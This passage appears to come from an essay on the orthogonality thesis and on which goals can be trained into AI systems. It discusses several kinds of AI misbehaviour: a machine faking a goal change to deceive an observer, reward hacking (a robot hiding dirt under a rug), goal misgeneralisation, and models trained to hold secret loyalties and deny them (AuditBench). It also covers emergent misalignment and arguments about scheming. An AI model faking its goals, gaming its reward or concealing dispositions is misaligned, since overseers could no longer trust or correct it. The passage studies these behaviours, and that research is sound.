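They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient by itself, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do.

In one of their examples, Alice chooses whether to be nice or mean to a machine, which then chooses whether to reward her. For instance, suppose Alice owns a steel press and decides whether to lend it to a paperclip machine that has promised to pay her. The machine then decides whether to pay.

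| What happens | Paperclips, in thousands | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the press | 10 | 2 |
| Alice lends it and the machine pays | 16 | 5 |
| Alice lends it and the machine doesn't pay | 20 | 0 |

If the machine cares only about paperclips, it won't pay once it has the press, because 20 is more than 16. Alice foresees this. She would get 0 by lending the press and 2 by keeping it, so she keeps it, and the machine makes only 10,000 clips.

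Now suppose that before Alice decides, the machine visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility as much as losing 10,000 clips. Its utility is then 20 − 10 = 10 if it doesn't pay and 16 if it does, so it will pay. Alice can see this, so she lends the press, and the machine makes 16,000 clips. Judged by its old goal, this is a better result than it would have got by keeping that goal.

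According to the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, a referee found this contradictory, because if the new behaviour is better by the old goal, the machine could adopt the behaviour and keep the goal. In the press game, though, Alice moves first and responds to the goal she sees, so the machine has to change its goal to get her to lend the press. The referee accepted that a case like this could work, but questioned how general it was and how reliably anyone could read another agent's utility function.

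The machine would do even better if it could fake the change. If Alice detects fakes with probability q and keeps the press whenever she does, faking gives the machine an average of 20 − 10q thousand clips, which is more than 16 thousand if q is below 40%. The machine should therefore really change its goal only if Alice is fairly good at spotting fakes. Repeated dealings could also make the change unnecessary, because a machine that needs the press every week has a reason to pay each time. But protecting its reputation isn't always reason enough, since a single betrayal may gain the machine more than all the later deals.

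Not every machine would make itself more honest, either. In another of their examples, a machine has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it is unsure. Suppose the machine loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If the machine can't lie, it announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the machine's average loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If everyone knows the machine can lie, the attacker learns nothing from it and raids the fields, and the loss is 2.

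In a stranger example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to spite it. Those extra paperclips would further its original goal.

### Could the machine keep its old goal after all?

A second referee objected that a different way of making decisions might achieve the same results. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt at the outset, and sticks to it even when breaking it would bring a better result. In the press game, a policy of paying yields 16,000 clips and a policy of not paying yields 10,000, as long as Alice can see which policy the machine has. An updateless machine would therefore pay Alice while still wanting nothing but paperclips. The referee thought machines would probably rather change their decision theory than their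 goals, and that this might undermine the whole argument. Miller and colleagues chose not to address the question.

Bostrom had similarly noticed that a machine might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that machines like it elsewhere had done the same. But he points out that the machine could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had that goal.

Decision theory also matters in an ultimatum that Häggström describes. A more powerful machine, devoted to preserving ecosystems, captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that switching leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström says that the ultimatum works on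 agents that follow either of the two classical decision theories, but seems not to work on those that follow functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every case. An outsider might find it easier to check a machine's goal than how it makes decisions, and Häggström's captor demands a new goal rather than new behaviour. Still, the objection suggests that changing its goal is one of several ways a machine could win trust, so we can't assume that an intelligent machine would choose it.

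### Three environments

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on a machine to change its goal to depend on how powerful other agents are. If the machine is by far the most powerful agent, it can keep its goal because it doesn't need to care how others treat it. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes. Those changes would depend partly on its intelligence, since a more intelligent machine would understand game theory better.

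In the third environment, many machines compete for the resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. They all have the same technology and don't coordinate to limit the competition. Let p be the share of a machine's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, for instance by being a loyal ally. The rest goes to its other goals. Suppose a machine earns 100 + 50p units of resources a day. If every machine has a p of 0.5, they all earn 125. One that raises its p to 0.6 earns 130, and the others must match it to survive. The same thing then happens at 0.6, and p climbs towards 1. All the machines would be better off with an agreed ceiling on p, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

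The machines might end up with nearly the same utility function, but Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The best goal for a machine to have may depend on the other machines' goals. Suppose that when an aggressive machine meets a passive one, the aggressive machine gets 4 and the passive one gets 1, while two passive machines get 2 each and two aggressive ones get nothing. If two thirds of the machines are aggressive, both types average 4/3, so neither has an advantage and the population stays mixed.

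The referee who raised updateless decision theory also pointed out that convergence might end the competition that causes it, because machines with the same goal could cooperate. Miller and colleagues replied in the paper that a shared goal such as making paperclips would help machines cooperate, but if each machine wants its own survival, their goals conflict even though they have the same form.

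Paperclips would not necessarily disappear from the machines' goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a third machine that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They might agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips by their new standard. The original paperclip maximiser would then have agreed to two changes and ended up wanting fewer paperclips. To prevent this, it could include in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. Miller and colleagues therefore think the weight on paperclips would probably never fall to zero. In the story that opens their paper, the machine ends up giving paperclips only a small weight, but still uses enough resources on them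 to have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

### Every environment or some environment

Miller and colleagues say their examples refute the "strong" orthogonality thesis but not the "weak" one, though they use these terms differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

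The strong thesis has a counterexample in a paperclip maximiser that is surrounded by powerful observers and intelligent enough to see that it should change its goal. This doesn't refute the weak thesis, because the same machine could keep its goal if it had no rivals. The published paper applies the weak thesis to a machine without rivals, while an earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, applies the full thesis. The draft is clearer, because a machine without rivals could keep nearly any goal, which makes the weak thesis true.

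The refutation succeeds if compatibility requires the goal to last, but the strong thesis is so demanding that much simpler cases would also refute it. In an environment where aliens destroyed every machine that counted sand, no level of intelligence would be compatible with counting sand for long. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible "in principle", so he isn't committed to every goal surviving in every environment.

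### Does intelligence set the limit?

In the press game, a superintelligence that doesn't need Alice's press has no reason to change its goal. A machine that needs the press but can't foresee how Alice will reason won't see a reason to change either. The change requires both an observer whose help the machine needs and enough intelligence to foresee how that observer will reason.

More intelligence could also make a change less likely. A machine clever enough to fool Alice more than 60% of the time would pretend to adopt the new goal and keep the old one, and a machine powerful enough to take the press wouldn't have to bargain. A machine that became dominant very quickly might therefore keep a goal that a slower one would have bargained away. The slower machine wouldn't go back to its old goal once it became dominant, because by then it would be judging by the new one. Two equally intelligent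 machines that both began by wanting paperclips could end up with different goals if one became dominant faster than the other, so this kind of instability doesn't set a level of intelligence above which nobody can want paperclips.

Ontological crises are different, because an agent can discover on its own that there are no souls. A more intelligent agent may find that its goal refers to nothing real, but only if the goal depended on a mistake about the world. Wanting paperclips doesn't seem to depend on one. To show that intelligence rules out ordinary goals, a critic would need something more like the difficulty Christiano suggests, which would affect those goals in every powerful agent able to modify itself. Christiano offers this as a possibility, and the work on tiling agents has not so far confirmed it.

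## Which goals can be specified and learned?

Even if a goal is coherent, stable and physically possible, developers may have no way to train a machine to have it. Bostrom allows for this in his footnote about practical difficulty. A goal is learnable if some feasible training process can reliably produce a system that has it.

Most of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes to collect more reward. To instil a goal this way, developers need a reward that expresses it, training situations that distinguish it from similar goals, and feedback that depends on the facts they care about.

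### Keep to one side

Suppose a hospital robot passes through two corridors on its way to the kitchen. We want people to be able to predict where it will go, so it should keep left in both corridors or right in both, and we don't mind which. The reward in each corridor depends only on where the robot is and what it does there. This is known as a Markov reward. We might try these numbers:

| | Reward for keeping left | Reward for keeping right |
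|---|---|---|
| First corridor | 3 | 5 |
| Second corridor | 4 | 2 |

Going left in both corridors earns 7, and so does going right in both. Unfortunately, going right and then left earns 9, so the robot will learn to switch sides.

No other numbers would work. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. Then

(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂).

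The left side of the equation is the combined total for the two policies we want, and the right side is the combined total for the two mixed policies. If both policies we want are optimal, each earns the highest possible total, M, so the mixed policies also earn 2M together. Neither mixed policy can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is also optimal. We can't make both policies we want even slightly better than both mixed ones, because the two sides would no longer be equal. The argument still holds if later rewards count for less, because L₂ and R₂ shrink by the same factor.

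In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved the opposite case, in which the agent should take different actions in two states. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type of definition, they showed that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them. A simple example is the task of having a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

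To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Developers don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer from these results how often they would run into the problem. They could check a particular task with an efficient algorithm from the same work, which either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But they would have to know the environment, since a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

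### Rewards with a memory

The robot's task becomes easy if the reward can depend on what happened earlier. We give it 1 point in the second corridor if it keeps to the same side as in the first, and 0 otherwise. Both policies we want earn 1, and the mixed ones earn 0.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) generalises this. If someone's preferences over histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, we can set the reward for each step to how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require a record of everything that has happened.

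For a Markov reward, preferences must meet a fifth condition. Adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken a preference between them but must never reverse it. Our robot's task breaks this condition because we want the robot to keep left if it kept left before, and to keep right if it kept right before.

Often a little memory is enough. The hospital robot needs to remember only one bit, which side it took in the first corridor. A "reward machine" is a small program that tracks the part of the history that matters. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this provides enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary Markov one, so standard training methods work again. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) reports that this kind of training produces effective policies.

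The limit that Abel and colleagues found therefore applies only to training on a Markov reward with a fixed description of the states. Some limits remain even when history is added. No utility function can represent the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals that limit an average, such as delivering as many meals as possible while keeping average energy use below some level, can break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But developers aren't confined to a single reward number. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list eleven formal languages for stating goals, including logical formulas and short programs, and class eight as more expressive than Markov reward.

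### A coin at the end of every level

Even a reward that expresses the goal perfectly may fit other goals just as well in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. For the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin at the right end of every training level, next to a wall.

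Compare an agent that wants the coin with one that wants to get to the right-hand end, and suppose both play well.

| | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Each training level (coin at the end) | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 training levels | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| New level (coin on a ledge off the direct route) | 10 | 0 |

More training levels of the same kind would not help, because the two agents would earn the same reward in all of them. The reward therefore does not favor either agent during training.

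When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, their trained agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue the wrong goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent included to show how often an agent gets the coin in passing. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

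The agent's behaviour also fits goals other than "get to the right-hand end", such as touching the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent walk through the wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so "keep moving right" describes its behaviour best. However, a second component of the agent, which estimated how much reward lay ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. The two components had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it doubtful that the agent as a whole had one definite goal.

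Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a game where it earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half. It was treating collecting keys, an instrumental goal, as a final goal.

### Levels that tell goals apart

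Developers can fix the coin problem by moving the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent found coins anywhere in new levels after training on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20%.

But somebody has to think of moving the coin, and moving it only occasionally may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the mouse can earn at most 1 point in any maze, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores, on average, at most 0.01 points below the best possible. If training stops once the average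 score is within 0.02 points of the best possible, it may well produce this mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging the mouse by its regret instead, meaning how far its score falls short of the best possible. An adversary looks for the mazes where the regret is largest, and training concentrates on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese can lose the full point in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret close to its minimum, the mouse will pursue the intended goal nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the available mazes.

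Their experiments partly support this. In two of the three games, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels did so. The best version worked in every game even when one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. A more realistic version had to estimate that score, and it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels.

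A method that judges a system only by its behaviour therefore can't tell competing goals apart if they agree in every situation it observes. Known methods can separate any two goals if someone, or an adversary, can find a situation that reveals the difference, but a finite amount of training will always leave some pairs unseparated. A builder who could write a goal directly into a machine, or read the goal it already has, would avoid this problem because they wouldn't need to infer the goal from behaviour.

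### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between rewards don't change which policies are best. Suppose a CoinRun level is ten squares long and a beginner never reaches the coin. To encourage it, we add 1 point for each square it moves to the right and subtract 1 for each square it moves back. When the level ends, we also subtract 1 point for each square it has advanced from the start. An agent that gets the coin gains 10 bonus points on the way, loses them at the end, and keeps the 10 points for the coin. An agent that falls into a pit on the fourth square gains 4 points, loses them, and ends with nothing. Every policy earns the same total as it would without the bonus points.

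This is potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. In the example, Φ is the number of squares the agent has advanced and γ is 1. Over a whole level, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) is left, which is the same for every policy.

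The deductions for moving back are essential. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for the Boston Marathon who wants to beat her time from the day before. If she doesn't mind getting slower, her best policy is to alternate slow and fast days so that she improves every other day forever.

Because of shaping, even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour can't show exactly which reward the agent is maximising. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards can fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. In one standard model, the agent acts somewhat randomly and its surroundings follow fixed rules. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour in this model determines the reward exactly, except for shaping and for changes to the reward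 in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

The ambiguity from shaping isn't a concern, because the agent has the same best policies either way. The two rewards seem to express one goal, and Abel and Ho compare them to an active and a passive sentence with the same meaning. The ambiguity about unreached situations caused the trouble in CoinRun, because the agent had only seen coins at the end of the level during training.

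### Clean floors and clean pictures

In CoinRun, the game program stores the coin's location and can reward the agent for reaching it. Outside a simulation, feedback has to come through some signal, such as a camera image, a sensor reading or a person's opinion.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point whenever a ceiling camera shows a clean floor. It can get the point by mopping for ten minutes or by pulling a rug over the dirt in one minute. Variety in training solved the coin problem because the reward was right in the unusual levels, but here an unusual case makes things worse, because the robot still gets its point when a dirty floor looks clean. Training then steers it towards making the floor look clean.

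Developers can use better signals. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and bases the reward on those observations. For example, an inspector could lift the rug after the robot has left and deduct 10 points for any dirt under it. If she checks one room in five, hiding dirt under the rug earns the robot an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 10) = −1 point, while mopping earns 1, so the robot has a good reason to mop. But the goal "satisfy the camera and the inspector" still fits the feedback perfectly, so "make the floor clean" can't fit it any better.

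Training doesn't necessarily produce a goal about signals. If the floor is clean whenever it looks clean, the reward fits both the goal of a clean floor and the goal of a floor that looks clean, so it doesn't determine which one the robot learns. People also learn everything through their senses, yet most parents want their children to be safe and would not be satisfied with convincing videos of safe children. Learning from signals can evidently produce goals about the world, although developers don't know how to copy the process that does this in people.

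This obstacle affects all known training methods that work outside a simulation. It makes goals about the world harder to instil and check, but nobody has shown that it makes them impossible to learn. It also may not apply to every possible builder. Even if some designs, such as AIXI-tl, can have only goals about their inputs, a builder who understood how another machine represents floors might be able to attach that machine's goal to the floor itself.

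### Does training pick goals at random?

When several goals fit the feedback equally well, the training method's bias determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They expect training to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that the agent can achieve more often. For example, an agent can collect keys more often than it can open chests.

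Some people think we can use counting to predict which goal a system will learn. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general argument that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. A careful version counts only the goals compatible with training, not all possible goals. Suppose a goal has to settle a yes-or-no question in each of 20 kinds of situation, and training covers 10 of them. Then 2^10 = 1,024 goals agree with everything in training, and only one of them is the intended goal. If all were equally likely, the chance of getting it would be less than 0.1%.

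In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize an argument of this kind from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own plans later. A schemer could have many different goals, so there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope object that training doesn't sample goals evenly, and that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, there are 1,024 ways to label ten new photographs as cats or dogs, and only one is entirely correct. Yet a network trained on other photographs will usually get most of the ten right.

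One reply is that networks generalise well because researchers worked hard to find techniques that made them do so. Before those techniques were found, it would have been reasonable to expect failure. We may now be in that position with the goals of very capable machines, and we might not get many attempts. This is a fair warning, but it relies on what researchers know about training and depends little on the counting argument.

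Others concede that the goals aren't equally likely. They argue only that many unintended goals fit, and that we understand the bias too poorly to be confident of getting the right one. This argument is more plausible and gives us a reason to check, but it doesn't give us a probability. Even the number of goals depends on how we count them, since every reward function has infinitely many shaped versions with the same optimal policies.

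The game experiments give each side something. An even draw between "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" would have sent the agent to the gem about half the time, so Belrose and Pope are right that training has preferences of its own. But if the developers wanted lines, those preferences worked against them. The comparison with photographs is also too comforting, because the new photographs are usually of the same kind as the old ones. The CoinRun agent did well in new levels of the same kind too. It went wrong when the coin was somewhere it had never been in training. Even then, it had learned something closely related to the coin's usual position, and not one of the countless bizarre goals that would also have fitted. (These agents were small game players, and language models may have different biases.)

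Every known training method has some bias, because any system that learns from limited examples has to favour some ways of extending them over others. But developers can change the bias by changing the network, the examples or the training algorithm. If one method keeps producing agents that prefer yellow gems to red lines, that is a limit of that method. To show that no known training method can produce a certain goal, critics would have to find a bias against it that all those methods share. Even then, someone could still build an agent with that goal without relying on training.

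## What do trained language models show?

A language model is a program trained on billions of human documents to predict text. Its developers then train it further, usually to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers can retrain these models cheaply and question them thousands of times, so they are the best place to look for evidence about which goals can go with which abilities.

One capable model with a strange final goal would show that the combination is possible and that people can build it. Researchers would have to compare many models to find out whether capability and goals are correlated. Neither kind of evidence would settle what a superintelligence would want, since it would be far more capable than the models studied and might be trained differently.

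One example is very weak evidence about whether capability correlates with good conduct. Suppose a developer shelves a highly capable model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This would count against the view that high capability always secures the conduct developers intend. But capability would still go with better conduct if, for example, nine out of ten weak models overstepped their authority and only one out of ten strong models did. To estimate a correlation, we would need to know how many models passed similar tests and how capable they were.

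A model that oversteps its authority may only be going too far in carrying out the task it was given, so overstepping would not show that it had a strange final goal.

### Does a language model have a final goal?

A language model can write as a nurse or a pirate, depending on the text it receives. If it is honest as the nurse and lies as the pirate, it is hard to say which role, if either, reflects the model's goals.

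*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model eight examples of harmful advice about finance or sport and then asked it other questions. When they presented the examples as demonstrations of how an assistant replies, 32% to 34% of the scored answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or hostile. When they presented the same material as documents, about 1% were. They did not retrain the model between the two conditions. A goal that the model held for its own sake should depend less on the format of the prompt.

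*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that language models have no goals of their own and take on only the goals that users give them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal. Most experiments detect a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter. To be a final goal, flattery would also have to guide the model's planning, so that a model prevented from flattering in one way would look for another, like the robot that hunts for the key to its charger.

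### Capable models with odd habits

The most direct experiments deliberately give a model an odd disposition and check whether it remains capable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, using 14 behaviours that included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to instil each behaviour. One trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had displayed the behaviour. They took the idea for the second method from a 2025 study of hidden objectives in language models by Marks and colleagues. They then trained each model, in one of two ways, not to admit to the behaviour. The 14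 behaviours, two methods of instilling them and two ways of training against admission produced 56 models. All 56 displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

The behaviours could be hard to find. Even with ten guesses per attempt, an automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58%.

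The models also seem to have stayed capable. Sheshadri and colleagues gave three of them four instruction-following tests, and on average they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance. The three also had unintended faults, sometimes inventing facts or wandering off topic and occasionally producing inappropriate content.

The 95.4% measures only instruction following, which is a small part of intelligence, so it is not a good test of Yudkowsky's proposal that a paperclip maximiser need be only 95% as efficient as other agents. Almost any extra training might also have lowered the score by a few points. To find out how much of the loss came from the odd behaviour, we would need to compare these models with one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary material.

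A greater limitation is that the models learned odd habits rather than odd final goals. The researchers trained them to play PRISM-4, and reminded them before each test that they were PRISM-4. A model that secretly favours a country while playing this role is quite different from a machine that would rearrange the world for that country's benefit. Still, the experiment shows that developers can use a few thousand conversations to give models with the same general abilities quite different dispositions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has since reused the training procedure for four of the behaviours.

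### Dispositions that come in bundles

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, to write programs with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The result shows that the model's dispositions are not entirely separate, because if they were, the training would have affected only its code.

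In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, they collected 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions that might bring out bad behaviour. Training on incorrect advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

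The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, only by rewarding incorrect answers. Such a reward carries much less information than a full written answer. They infer that the model already had something like a malicious character and that training only had to select it. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

They looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity inside a network into many simpler features. Among 2.1 million features, they found the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

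Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also attributes the effect to characters the model has already learned. On this account, a story character who hands over sabotaged code is usually wicked in other ways too, so training can more easily shift the model toward that kind of character than teach it a single bad habit.

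However, the effect is less reliable than the first experiments suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then repeated the training with a different random starting point. Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley's team chose its eight main questions after seeing the results. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

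Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in most cases by stopping training earlier. At the last point before misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating misalignment from task learning. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task but found no strong run that learned the task at least as well and stayed better aligned in general. Both findings could be right, because stopping early usually means learning the narrow task a little less well.

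Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), recovery also looked almost immediate at first, but largely because the harmful and harmless examples differed in length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Is it one bundle or several?

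If all these models were adopting the same wicked character, models with the same overall rate of bad answers should misbehave in the same ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by retraining eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery of the user's opinions, and left out items from the field each model had been retrained on.

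They scored each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If a model used to deceive in 20% of its answers and now does so in 60%, its score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now deceptive.

They found 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical rates of bad answers on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in these models, but it raised the average score for discrimination to 0.18. So the overall rate indicates roughly how much a model has changed, but not how. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, but less evenly between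 kinds of task. For example, models trained on bad tutoring gave many more misaligned answers to tutoring questions than models trained on bad critiques did.

The bundles therefore seem real but fairly loose. The *AuditBench* models also support this. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 conversations for behaviour they hadn't intended and found only one reproducible kind, which came from a mistake in their training data. Their checks could have missed subtler changes, but a model can evidently acquire a secret loyalty without obviously becoming broadly malicious.

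Bundles matter to the orthogonality thesis mainly when the thesis is about what people can build. If training could produce only the sorts of character that appear in human writing, large categories of goals might be out of reach, and Armstrong's Incompleteness might be true. The experiments show that some changes are easier than others, but not that training has this limit. A developer who wants an unusual combination may have to choose the examples carefully. Bundling also casts doubt on the idea that developers could adjust a model's values one at a time, like the columns of numbers in the steel machines.

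The experiments provide less evidence about correlation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment (r = 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), and the two that consistently became misaligned both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. They also trained each model only once on each set of data, and their most affected model had lost some of its abilities, so part of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. Both teams measured how easily bad training makes a model misaligned, and a large model might be easier to misalign this way but still behave better than a small one without such training.

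### Do preferences become more coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

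They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer in the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which describes how much the utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. If x has an average utility of 3, y has 1, and both variances are 2, then the fraction is 2/2 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

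The utilities predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which a money pump can exploit. If a model chose at random, a quarter of groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. Larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the average rating of the possible results, which they should equal under expected utility theory.

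This test could have failed, unlike the recipe that turns any behaviour into the pursuit of a goal. Mazeika and colleagues checked the utilities they had calculated against choices they hadn't used in the calculation, and the fit was poorer for small models. They could also partly predict the utilities from the activity inside the networks.

But the models may not have goals in the fuller sense. Each had to answer A or B and couldn't say that it was unable to compare the options. Swapping the order of the options also makes a model that always answers "A" look exactly indifferent. The experiment therefore can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. That would require a test like his extra dollar for the Fabergé egg.

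The answers also show only what a model says it would choose. A novelist who knew Sherlock Holmes well could answer thousands of such questions consistently as Holmes would, without sharing his tastes. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this objection by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to other answers, but it still tests only what the models say.

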